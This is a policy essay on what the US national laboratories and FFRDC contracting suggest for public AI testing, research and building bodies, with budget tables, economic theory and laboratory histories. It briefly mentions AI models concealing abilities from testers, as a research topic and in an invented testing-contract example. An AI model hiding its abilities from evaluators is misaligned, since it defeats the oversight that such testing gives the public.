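# What the US national laboratories suggest for permanent public AI research institutions

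## What the national laboratories are and what is proposed for AI

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) funds 17 national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. The government set up two of them, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, during the Second World War to help make the atomic bomb. Both later took on other work and still exist some eighty years later. Their record interests people who think the government will need lasting expertise of its own in artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which private companies now lead. Some of these people want a permanent public body that tests AI systems, while others want one that studies them or one that builds them. "A national laboratory for AI" can mean any of the three, and the existing laboratories are a better precedent for some than for others.

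### The 17 laboratories

Ten of the laboratories belong to DOE's Office of Science, which conducts most of the department's basic research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). They run X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers that few universities could afford, and scientists from elsewhere come to use them. In fiscal year 2023, Argonne, near Chicago, had 7,135 of these visiting users and 3,994 full-time-equivalent employees.

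Four more laboratories do applied work under other DOE offices (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2025). Idaho works on nuclear energy, Savannah River on environmental clean-up, and the National Energy Technology Laboratory on fossil fuels. The fourth is the National Laboratory of the Rockies, until recently called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. They design US nuclear weapons and maintain the existing ones under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE. They also differ from the science laboratories in that much of their work is secret, the NNSA is both their main customer and their overseer, and no private company sells the product. Their three directors must state in writing every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, a duty with no equivalent at Argonne.

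The weapons laboratories are also by far the largest. The three of them accounted for half of the 17 laboratories' $23.7 billion in costs in fiscal year 2025 (the twelve months to September 2025), according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). About $4.0 billion of the total was work for customers other than DOE, mostly under arrangements that let a laboratory lend its equipment and skills to another agency that needs them. The table shows these costs alongside DOE's own funding for the laboratories, added up from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

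| Billions of dollars | Costs, 2025 | Of which for customers other than DOE | DOE funding, 2026 | DOE funding requested, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science laboratories (10) | 8.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Applied laboratories (4) | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Weapons laboratories (3) | 11.9 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| All 17 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 21.4 | 23.0 |

(The columns do not line up exactly. The costs include work for outside customers and leave out large construction projects, while the DOE funding does the reverse.)

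The last column is only the administration's request to Congress, but it shows how much funding changes can differ between groups in a single budget. The request would raise the weapons laboratories' funding by 27% and cut the other laboratories' funding by 13%. The National Laboratory of the Rockies would lose 52%, a cut that pv magazine USA (2026), a solar industry publication, called "staggering".

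The total number of staff across the system is harder to establish. The National Laboratories' *At a Glance* (2025) lists full-time equivalents for each laboratory in fiscal year 2023, including 306 at Ames in Iowa, 2,137 at Fermilab outside Chicago, 2,754 at Brookhaven on Long Island, 3,994 at Argonne and 6,475 at Idaho. Those five laboratories spent about $295,000 per employee that year. If the other twelve spend at a similar rate, the system employs roughly 80,000 people. This is only an estimate, and spending per employee varies considerably, from about $210,000 at Ames to $330,000 at Argonne.

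### Who owns, who pays and who employs

Federal employees run one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At the other 16, the government owns the site and most of the facilities and pays the costs, while a separate organization, the operating contractor, employs the staff and manages the daily work. The contractor may be a university (Iowa State runs Ames), a partnership (Stony Brook University and the nonprofit Battelle run Brookhaven), or a company formed for the purpose. The sponsor is the federal agency that funds the laboratory over the long term and sets its purpose. For these 16, the sponsor is DOE, which keeps a small office of federal employees at each site to supervise the contractor. Argonne's site office has a 2026 budget of $4.4 million, compared with $910 million in DOE funding for the laboratory.

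A contract lasts up to five years. Before it expires, the sponsor reviews the laboratory and can either extend the contract, by up to five years at a time, or invite other organizations to compete for it. Repeated extensions can keep a contract in place for decades. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, has operated under the same one since 1964. The government instead opened Fermilab's contract to competition, and Fermi Forward Discovery Group replaced Fermi Research Alliance on January 1, 2025. The land and the accelerators remained federal property throughout. The government can therefore remove a contractor without closing a laboratory, which is a large part of the arrangement's appeal.

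Legally, a laboratory of this kind is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which one agency funds over the long term and an outside organization runs. Marcy Gallo of the Congressional Research Service counts 41 FFRDCs in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), of which DOE sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. They did 17% of all federally funded research and development in 2024, up from 5% in 1953. Only 26 of them are laboratories, while ten produce studies and advice and five help agencies specify, integrate and test complicated systems. The work of those five is closer to what an AI testing body would do than anything at Fermilab is.

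Under federal procurement rules, an FFRDC must meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. It may have access that an ordinary contractor does not, including to sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data. In return, it must act objectively and independently, stay free of conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Before founding an FFRDC, the sponsoring agency must make sure it has enough expertise to judge the center's performance, so the government still needs its own experts.

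An ordinary agency differs from an FFRDC mainly in how it employs people. Its scientists are civil servants, subject to federal pay and hiring rules that mostly do not bind the contractors that run FFRDCs. Gallo traces the FFRDC to a belief among officials in the 1940s that the government was too inflexible to recruit and keep good scientists, which many people still believe. The contractor's staff have no official power. They can advise that a weapon is unsafe or a reactor design is poor, but only a federal official can act on that advice.

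In a university group working on a federal grant, the professor usually proposes the question, publishes the answer and applies for money elsewhere when the grant ends. The agency cannot redirect the group to an urgent problem the next year, and the group has no standing right to see secret or proprietary data. The group also cannot easily keep a team of engineers together for twenty years in case someone needs them. An FFRDC can do these things, but it depends heavily on one customer.

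To soften that dependence, DOE lets laboratory leaders spend part of the money on research they choose, through laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD). A laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of nearly all the work it does, for DOE or anyone else, and spends the proceeds on projects its staff propose. Congress limits the percentage, and DOE must agree to each project before it starts. DOE traces LDRD to its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose officials thought some discretion would keep the laboratories intellectually alive and help them keep their best people. In 2025, LDRD paid for 2,648 projects at a cost of $1.01 billion, or 4.25% of the laboratories' cost base. The three weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of that. Fermilab's rate was 0.74% and Livermore's was 5.92%, so some laboratories have much more of this discretion than others.

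### Three different institutions for AI

A public evaluator tests AI models made by others. The United States already has one, a Commerce Department center called CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and is not an FFRDC. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

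The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities, as the innovation-policy group SSTI reported at the time. CAISI's acronym gained an S after President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026. The order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and other documents, except statutes.

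As Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law already covers under "artificial intelligence". That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, whereas "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Usage since then has been mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in a recent DOE announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their descriptions. In federal documents, then, an "SI system" is an AI system. For example,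 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide to measuring the extra ability that people get from AI.

A public research laboratory would study AI without building frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. It might study why models fail or how to tell whether one is concealing something, and it could spend years on questions that companies have little reason to fund. The nearest existing example may be a pair of AI centers that NIST set up with MITRE, a nonprofit that operates several FFRDCs. They fit loosely, since they concentrate on uses of AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

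A public builder trains large AI models itself. The Department of Energy (DOE) is moving in this direction with the Genesis Mission, its program to apply AI to science through the national laboratories. DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests continued support for one part of the program, the Transformational AI Models Consortium.

The national laboratories are a closer precedent for some of these three institutions than for others. The most obvious precedent is for a builder, because the laboratories have built and run enormous machines for decades. But an FFRDC is supposed to do work that existing contractors cannot do as effectively, and several companies already train frontier models, so a builder would need a purpose that those companies do not serve. A research laboratory would meet that test more easily. The precedent for an evaluator is weaker in one important respect.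 The weapons laboratories assess weapons that they designed and know in detail, whereas CAISSI assesses private companies' products and sees what the companies agree to show it. The FFRDC rules on suppliers' proprietary data may be more useful to an evaluator than the history of the weapons laboratories.

### Talent, money, independence and usefulness

People look to the laboratories' history for help with four practical questions about a public AI institution. Perhaps the most pressing is whether it could recruit good staff. The laboratories are free from civil service pay rules, which has helped them hire physicists and engineers, whose main alternative was often a university. AI specialists can work for companies that pay far more than universities do, and it is unclear whether a contractor spending public money could come close to those salaries.

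Congress sets laboratory funding annually, even when a laboratory's contract lasts five years or has run since 1964. The proposed halving of the National Laboratory of the Rockies' funding would leave its legal status unchanged. Permanent legal status would therefore give an AI institution less financial security than it might seem to, especially one that builds AI systems and has a large computing bill every year.

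An FFRDC must be objective, but it gets most of its income from an agency that might dislike its findings and that decides whether to renew its contract. An AI evaluator also faces pressure from industry. CAISI needs companies' consent to test their models, and NIST describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the government. Even an honest body in that position could find it awkward to publish unfavorable findings.

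A permanent institution may not stay useful. Gallo reports a long-running worry in Congress about "mission creep", the spread of FFRDCs into work that others could do as well or better. Across all FFRDCs, the share of federally funded work that was basic research fell from 38% in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. These percentages alone don't show whether the FFRDCs were adapting well or slowly losing their purpose. AI changes much faster than nuclear physics did, so an institution founded around today's models would have to decide within a few years whether to move into different work.

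## Theory: when a government should keep its own experts

A government that needs technical work can employ people to do it or contract it out. By 1961 the United States contracted out most of this work, and President John F. Kennedy asked for a review of the practice. The Bureau of the Budget responded with its *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell.

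### The Bell Report

Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and over 80% of the work took place outside the government. Bell and his co-signatories, who included the defense secretary and the head of NASA, approved of using outside contractors because they thought contracts brought in talent and competing ideas that the government could not gather by itself. But they insisted that full-time officials, answerable to the President and Congress, should decide what work to do and judge the results. The government therefore had to be a "sophisticated buyer", one that knows what it wants and how to get it. Officials who cannot follow a technical argument tend to adopt their outside adviser's conclusion, so the adviser in effect makes the decision.

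A government can lose this competence gradually, through contracts that each look sensible. In 1962, contractors offered better pay and facilities and often got the more interesting work. Government laboratories kept the routine tasks and had to check the contractors' work, which made them unattractive to the best scientists. The report also admitted that officials lacked good technical criteria for telling well-run research from badly run research, so they tended to check whether the paperwork was in order.

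Bell's group concluded that the government needed first-class laboratories of its own to give it the competence to make decisions that rest on scientific judgement, and to supply it with managers. They thought government laboratories had a natural advantage in tests and evaluations that support an agency's own decisions. They also saw merit in having contractors run very complex and costly facilities for the government, as at the atomic laboratories. Applied to AI, this reasoning would put testing inside the government and might have contractors run large computing projects.

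The main obstacle was pay. Kennedy (1962) wrote to both houses of Congress, urging them to bring federal salaries into line with private ones that session. The Bureau of the Budget also suggested a "Government institute", a public corporation supervised by a cabinet officer or agency head, with its own board, hiring system and pay scale. Some people now want a similar institution for AI.

The report drew on questionnaires from 10 agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and on interviews at 28 sites. These are the views of people inside the system, and nobody compared how agencies with strong and weak technical staffs had fared. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) mostly agreed with the conclusions, but the board advises the Defense Department, so it was not really an outsider either.

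### What a contract leaves out

The Bell Report explains why a buyer needs expertise, but says less about when the government should stop buying and do the work itself. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gave economists a more exact way to think about that choice. It starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. If one could, it would hardly matter who employed the staff, because the government could impose the same requirements either way. In practice someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and in the paper's model that is whoever owns the facility or holds the right to run it.

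A single manager runs the facility and can work on two kinds of idea. A cost idea takes effort *e*, saves *c(e)* and lowers quality by *b(e)*. A quality idea takes effort *i* and adds *β(i)*, after allowing for what it costs to run. Neither idea breaches the contract. The total gain to society is:

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

A private contractor can adopt the cost idea without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving. The quality idea earns the contractor nothing unless the government agrees to pay for it, and the model assumes that the two sides split that gain equally. The contractor therefore gains:

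*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*

The harm to quality, *b(e)*, has dropped out, so the contractor has no reason to care about it. A government employee does have to care, because either idea needs the government's approval. But the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If *λ* is the share of the idea's value that would leave with the employee, the employee gets half of that share:

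*(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

Contractors therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little, while employees do too little of both. In this model, a contractor is always cheaper than an employee, but the quality may be better or worse.

### An invented testing contract

Suppose an agency pays for safety tests on 20 AI models a year, with a written report on each within 30 days. All figures here are invented. The manager of the tests could replace the specialists who probe each model by hand with an automated set of questions. This would save $3.0 million, but it would take $1.0 million worth of effort and the dangers it missed would do $2.8 million of harm to the public, for a net loss to society of $0.8 million. The manager could also develop a better way of finding abilities that a model conceals. This would be worth $2.0 million and take $0.5 million worth of effort,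 for a net gain of $1.5 million.

A company would do both. It would make $2.0 million on the automated questions and $0.5 million on the better method, and its reports would still arrive on time. A government employee would not pursue the automated questions, because a million dollars' worth of effort would earn them at most $0.1 million, half of the $0.2 million net benefit. They would develop the better method only if they were hard enough to replace. If 60% of its value would leave with them, they would get $0.6 million, just enough to justify the effort. At 40%, they would get $0.4 million and would not develop it.

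Suppose instead that the agency is buying an AI model and can require it to match rival models on an agreed set of tasks. That requirement would catch most shoddy work, so the same cost saving might do only $0.3 million of harm. The other figures stay the same.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Cost idea | Quality idea | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a company | −0.8 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
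| Testing by government staff, hard to replace (60%) | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Testing by government staff, easy to replace (40%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building by a company | +1.7 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Building by government staff, hard to replace (60%) | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Building by government staff, easy to replace (40%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the company is better at building whatever the government's staff are like, but the government is better at testing only if its staff have enough reason to improve the tests.

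### Why testing is harder to buy than building

Hart and colleagues count weapons procurement among the clear cases for private supply. The government can state how a weapon must perform, and private firms have stronger reasons to improve the design. Much of this argument also applies to AI models that a government might build itself. An agency can run two models on the same tasks and see which does better, although it may struggle to compare their hidden flaws.

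A tester produces a judgement, which is much harder to compare. A careless test and a thorough one will both find a harmless model harmless, so the agency cannot tell from the result which one it paid for. It might find out only from a second tester or an accident. The work would also change with every new generation of models. Hart and colleagues favor government employees where needs are that unpredictable, as in foreign policy, because a contractor can demand more money each time the government's needs change.

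In their theory, competition usually strengthens the case for private suppliers if the customer can judge quality and wants it. They doubt that convicts should choose their own prisons, since prisons might compete by tolerating drugs and making escape easy. AI companies that chose their own testers would be similarly tempted to pick lenient ones.

Existing practice roughly fits this reasoning. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checking was costly, and the possible harm to outsiders was large or uncertain. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those requiring access to a model's inner workings. Private firms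 could do security audits and simpler tests under public oversight. But they did not measure which regimes worked best, so their comparison mostly shows what governments have chosen to do.

Direct tests of the theory conflict, and they come from services that have little to do with research or testing. In Stockholm, chance largely decides whether a patient gets a public or a private ambulance. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) found that private ambulances did better on cost and response times, which the contract covered, but that their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, which it did not cover. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) found that death rates in Swedish elderly care fell after private providers entered and competition increased. The ambulance result is probably the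 better guide to a testing contract with one supplier, because a patient in an emergency cannot shop around.

The model also assumes that the government can see quality falling, even if it could not prove this in court. An agency without technical staff might not notice, so the Bell Report's point about the competent buyer applies here too. Whether a better buyer can fix the problem is still an open question. *Procure Better*, a project at the Swedish research institute IFN, examines what happened when Stockholm brought more expertise and stricter requirements to its ambulance contracts.

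### The case against a public body

The zeros in the table are a serious objection to public testing. AI testing is young and needs new methods, but government staff who are easy to replace gain little by inventing them. Even staff who are hard to replace benefit only if the agency can pay them more, which civil service pay scales often prevent. The model leaves out curiosity and public spirit, so it probably understates how much government scientists would innovate. The concern is not new. *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998) treats ownership as the main source of the incentive to innovate, and argues that contracts and regulation can meet many social goals without state ownership. Murtinu, Foss and Klein, in *The Entrepreneurial State*, likewise object to officials directing applied technology as well as basic research.

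Politicians may also choose between the two arrangements for their own benefit. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician will privatize too much, because a contract is worth a larger bribe than a job. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will keep too much work inside the government. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A public AI tester that relied on companies for access to their models would be exposed to industry influence, though less than a tester the companies paid.

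Any permanent institution also has an interest in its own budget, so one that tests for dangers has some reason to keep finding them, and one that builds machines has some reason to call the next one essential. The Bureau of the Budget observed that managers of nonprofit contractors have a strong interest in keeping their institutions going, and warned that conflicts of interest can arise with or without a profit motive.

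### Where an FFRDC falls

An FFRDC such as a DOE laboratory is partly public and partly private, because the government owns the site and an outside organization operates it. Hart and colleagues discuss this kind of arrangement in a footnote, where they treat the operator as in control while its contract lasts. The laboratories would therefore count as private in their model.

In the model, a contractor keeps whatever it saves, but DOE reimburses its laboratories' costs, so most of any saving goes back to the government. This gives the contractor less reason to cut corners but also less reason to economize. The Bell Report criticized contracts that cover costs and add a fixed fee for weakening the incentive to economize, and said they probably pushed costs up. Audits are needed to establish how the laboratories' contractors respond in practice.

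Besides freeing a public tester from civil service pay rules, the arrangement therefore weakens the incentive to do cheap, superficial tests.

### When a nuclear comparison is sound

These theories apply to many kinds of work, but arguments for public AI institutions often rely on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from that history. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web for works in English and following their references. Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

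The works fall into four problem areas. Some examine the 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control atomic energy. Others draw on Cold War ideas about rivalry and deterrence. Many propose international agreements or bodies, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A newer group, which includes the study by Stein and colleagues, looks at domestic safety rules.

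Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ greatly. The comparison supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Rivals might reject an AI agreement for the same reason, however different the technologies are.

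The review's selection rules favor this conclusion somewhat, because they exclude critics who dismiss the analogy without studying a nuclear case. Hatz also acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun with different policies. The review offers little direct evidence about permanent public laboratories, because they are not one of its four problem areas.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to distrust the comparison between AI and nuclear technology: AI has far more uses, it needs no scarce ingredient like plutonium, and its strategic value grows gradually. These are strong objections to copying nuclear treaties, which depend on controlling scarce materials. They matter less for a testing laboratory, because the case for one is that the government needs technical judgement it cannot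 reliably buy.

The more important difference for a laboratory is who has the knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable in Washington on February 10, 2026, where more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organizations discussed the nuclear comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, co-organized and funded the event. Participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete". Several objected to the Manhattan Project as a model because private companies now build most advanced AI and the government cannot control it through secrecy or direct command.

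Participants did think the government should get better at testing. AI models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at another, so a general safety certificate may be little evidence that a model is safe for a particular use. Participants favored repeated tests that involve engineers and operators and examine how people and the AI system work together. They doubted that anyone could apply the nuclear nonproliferation system to AI in one step. The event focused on AI in nuclear weapons systems, so some of its conclusions about testing may not apply to ordinary commercial models.

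In a paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread gradually, as electricity did. An AI laboratory might have to win lasting support without a wartime emergency like the one that led to the first national laboratories.

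## Case histories: how the laboratories outlived their first tasks

The US government meant its wartime nuclear laboratories to be temporary, as the trade publication Power Magazine notes. By August 1945, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge had finished the work they were founded to do. People inside and outside the laboratories then seriously questioned their purpose at least three times: just after the war, in the 1970s, and in the early 1990s, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons.

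The historian Peter Westwick covers the early decades in *The National Labs*, a 2003 book about Los Alamos, Livermore, Berkeley, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven between 1947 and 1974. In a review of the book, fellow historian Hoddeson (2004) explains that Westwick treats the six as a single system centered on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that took over the bomb project. The directors formed a club, but each defended their own laboratory and they made little progress on common problems. If Westwick is right, a laboratory's prospects depended partly on having work that the other five did not.

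### 1945–47: Los Alamos and Oak Ridge after the war

Los Alamos had no formal reason to exist once the war ended, according to *The Postwar Laboratory* (Meade, 2016). *Norris E. Bradbury*, a memoir from the National Academies Press, describes "considerable outcry" to abolish it. Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, agreed to replace Robert Oppenheimer as director for six months, or until Congress decided what to do about atomic energy, but he stayed for 25 years.

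Norris Bradbury's immediate problem at Los Alamos was that people were leaving. Bartman (2024) writes in *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* that the laboratory had employed about 3,000 people during the war, and only about 1,400 stayed. In February 1946 the town's water pipes froze for several weeks. Bradbury announced that the laboratory would stop paying departing employees' moving costs that September, which forced undecided employees to choose. He also used Operation Crossroads, a series of bomb tests in the Pacific, to give the remaining staff a common goal, although he thought the tests were a waste of time.

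Bartman writes for the laboratory's own magazine, which quotes a colleague calling Bradbury the laboratory's "savior". Its customer, General Leslie Groves, probably mattered more. Groves, who ran the wartime project, wanted more and better bombs, and only Los Alamos could develop them. One of the laboratory's historians told Bartman that Groves never considered closing it. In the spring of 1946, Groves approved the town's first permanent housing, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. In August, Congress passed the law that created the AEC, which took over on January 1, 1947.

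That same August, six of the laboratory's leaders drafted a plan for its future, which Meade reproduces. They pointed to its $75 million of facilities and to several fields, such as the physics of shock waves, where no other laboratory had the same equipment and experience. But they wanted to stop making bomb parts, engineering particular models and running bomb tests. They thought research always suffers when it competes with urgent work for "the same people, the same lathes", and that the armed forces could look after the existing weapons.

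Los Alamos gave up most of its production work. By 1953, plants in Texas and Colorado were assembling the weapons and making their plutonium cores. But the laboratory kept designing and testing weapons. Its director also assesses the existing weapons every year, a duty that makes Los Alamos very hard to close and resembles the one its leaders tried to give away in 1946.

Oak Ridge had a different problem, because the AEC was moving its reactor research to Argonne. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Weinberg saves ORNL* describes how Alvin Weinberg, the new head of the physics division, traveled to Argonne and made a gentleman's agreement with its director that Argonne would have the power reactors and Oak Ridge would concentrate on unusual research reactors. This fits Westwick's account rather well, since Oak Ridge found a place in the system by not competing with Argonne.

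The weapons laboratories competed with each other. Edward Teller, who thought Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb, left in 1951 and helped found Livermore. Livermore worked more closely with the armed forces, and by the late 1950s Los Alamos was falling behind in warheads for long-range missiles, according to Bartman. The rivalry gave the government a second source of designs, but it was not obviously good for Los Alamos.

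### The 1970s: energy research and new users

The laboratories had begun to branch out before the energy crisis. From 1958 to 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests, and Bradbury worried that weapons scientists would leave if they had nothing else to do. A Los Alamos historian told Bartman that other projects would "hold people in reserve" until weapons work resumed. Los Alamos worked on nuclear rockets and on satellites that could detect nuclear explosions. The AEC supplied all of Oak Ridge's money until 1961. A decade later, about 14% of the laboratory's $100 million budget came from other agencies, mostly for civil defense, desalination, space travel and cancer research.

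Budgets then fell in the early 1970s. At Argonne, a staff body founded to advise on research became involved in disputes over jobs, and managers resented its interference, according to Science for the People's *Accelerating the Struggle*. When Oak Ridge scientists argued for a national environmental laboratory, the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy opposed them because he did not want environmental work to taint the nuclear laboratories.

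The oil crisis of 1973 made other kinds of energy research urgent. Congress replaced the AEC with a broader energy agency, which became part of DOE in 1977. Los Alamos tried to extract heat from dry underground rock and worked on solar power and superconducting transmission lines. National spending on energy research rose from $1.1 billion in 1971 to $6.1 billion in 1981, though inflation accounted for most of the increase.

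Energy never became the main business of the weapons laboratories. President Ronald Reagan's military buildup brought them back to weapons, and by 1992 research unrelated to weapons took only about a quarter of their budgets, according to The American Prospect (1992). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, written for Congress in 1993, reports that the operating funds of the three weapons laboratories rose by 58% after inflation between 1979 and 1992, compared with 15% for DOE's six other large laboratories. Argonne's funds fell by a tenth. Extra sponsors helped a laboratory through a bad decade, but they did less for it than a well-funded main sponsor.

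Laboratories without weapons work relied more on their machines. Hallonsten and Heinze (2016), in *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, studied how two particle physics laboratories, SLAC in California and DESY in Hamburg, changed their purpose over some fifty years. They distinguish four kinds of gradual change:

- Layering adds new research alongside the old.
- Conversion puts existing equipment or staff to a new use.
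- Displacement ends one activity and puts another in its place.
- Dismantling ends an activity without replacing it.

SLAC began in the early 1960s with one long accelerator for particle physics, and it could have closed once physicists had learned what they could from the machine. In 1970 it started building SPEAR, a ring in which electrons and their antimatter counterparts circulate and collide. Circulating electrons also give off X-rays, which are useful for studying materials and biological molecules. In an example of layering, outside scientists added instruments to catch the X-rays while the physicists ran their own experiments. By the early 1990s the physicists had stopped using SPEAR and the X-ray users had taken it over. SLAC also converted its original accelerator several times, and since 2009 a third of it has powered an X-ray laser.

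SLAC therefore never had to replace its whole purpose at once. The X-ray researchers started as guests and were already there to take over the machine when particle physicists no longer needed it. The laboratory's formal organization changed more slowly, and the X-ray group, a distinct unit from the late 1970s, did not become a division of SLAC until the 1990s.

Outside users also gave a laboratory supporters elsewhere, as long as it treated them well. In 1963 the physicist Leon Lederman, speaking for discontented users, complained that Brookhaven favored scientists from its own region and was not a "truly national laboratory". According to Hoddeson, this idea of a national laboratory influenced the decision to put Fermilab in the Midwest. Westwick considers facilities for outside researchers part of what defines a national laboratory.

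The government considered closing laboratories in these lean years but closed none. David Packard, the electronics entrepreneur who led one federal review, warned that "preservation of the laboratory is not a mission". Hallonsten and Heinze found that the civilian laboratories went through three cycles of growing and shrinking budgets. Since the 1960s, new money has mostly gone to existing laboratories rather than new ones. Established laboratories thus had an advantage whenever Congress wanted to fund a new field.

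### 1992–95: the end of nuclear testing

The United States conducted its last full nuclear test in September 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by 1993 the country was not designing any new nuclear weapons. The three weapons laboratories still had combined budgets of $3.4 billion and more than 24,000 regular employees. Their funding had risen until 1992 and barely dropped in 1993, partly because the nuclear weapons account also paid for a huge environmental clean-up.

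Science-based stockpile stewardship replaced explosive nuclear testing. Scientists check weapons by examining aging parts, conducting experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and feeding the results into computer models. The University of California President's Council on the National Laboratories described the laboratories' program as underlying the US commitment to negotiate a complete test ban. The council was not neutral, since it advised the university that ran Los Alamos and Livermore and recommended that the university keep running them. But a president who gave up testing needed another way to know that the weapons worked, and only the weapons laboratories could provide one.

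Congress had become less friendly to the laboratories. A report by its auditors, GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995), found that they lacked clearly defined missions. Bills introduced in 1995 and 1996 would have set up a commission to close laboratories, cut their staff by a third or more, or abolished DOE, according to DOE officials in *Fixing the National Laboratory System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). Sternberg's *National Labs Resist GOP Assault* reports that DOE campaigned to save itself, partly by promising to shrink and restructure the laboratories. All nine large laboratories survived. The weapons laboratories' budgets for 1998 were about $3.5 billion, a modest fall after inflation.

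### Two readings of mission drift

The best-known criticism from this period came from a Department of Energy task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola. Its 23 members were mostly business executives and academic scientists, Physics Today reported. In 1995, after a ten-month study, they concluded that the laboratory system was too big for its work. They blamed inefficient management, surplus capacity in weapons design, and politics that had made downsizing difficult.

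Galvin's group also found it ironic that the laboratories were "searching so hard" for new missions when their traditional ones still offered plenty of important work. The group accepted that laboratories could apply their skills to new problems, but said this did not justify entering fields that universities and companies already covered well. In particular, developing technology mainly for private companies was not an appropriate mission. On this reading, mission drift, or "mission creep", happens mostly because an institution is looking for reasons to exist.

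Congress had been urging the laboratories to pass technology to industry since 1980, and the Clinton administration wanted them to form more industrial partnerships. Robert Crease, Brookhaven's historian, argued in *The national labs and their future* that people who called the laboratories "Cold War relics" misunderstood their mission, though he accepted that the three weapons laboratories had to change.

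A more favorable reading is that apparently unrelated work can preserve skills until the government needs them. The best-documented example is an accelerator at Los Alamos. According to *Accelerating innovation* (Keenan, Phippen and Steeves, 2022), the physicist Louis Rosen proposed it in 1962 for studying subatomic particles. Rosen and Bradbury also hoped it would attract a new generation of scientists, since many of the wartime scientists had left. The Johnson administration opposed the project, but Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico secured the money for it. A colleague recalled that Rosen used part of a grant for studying rock to dig a trench for the accelerator.

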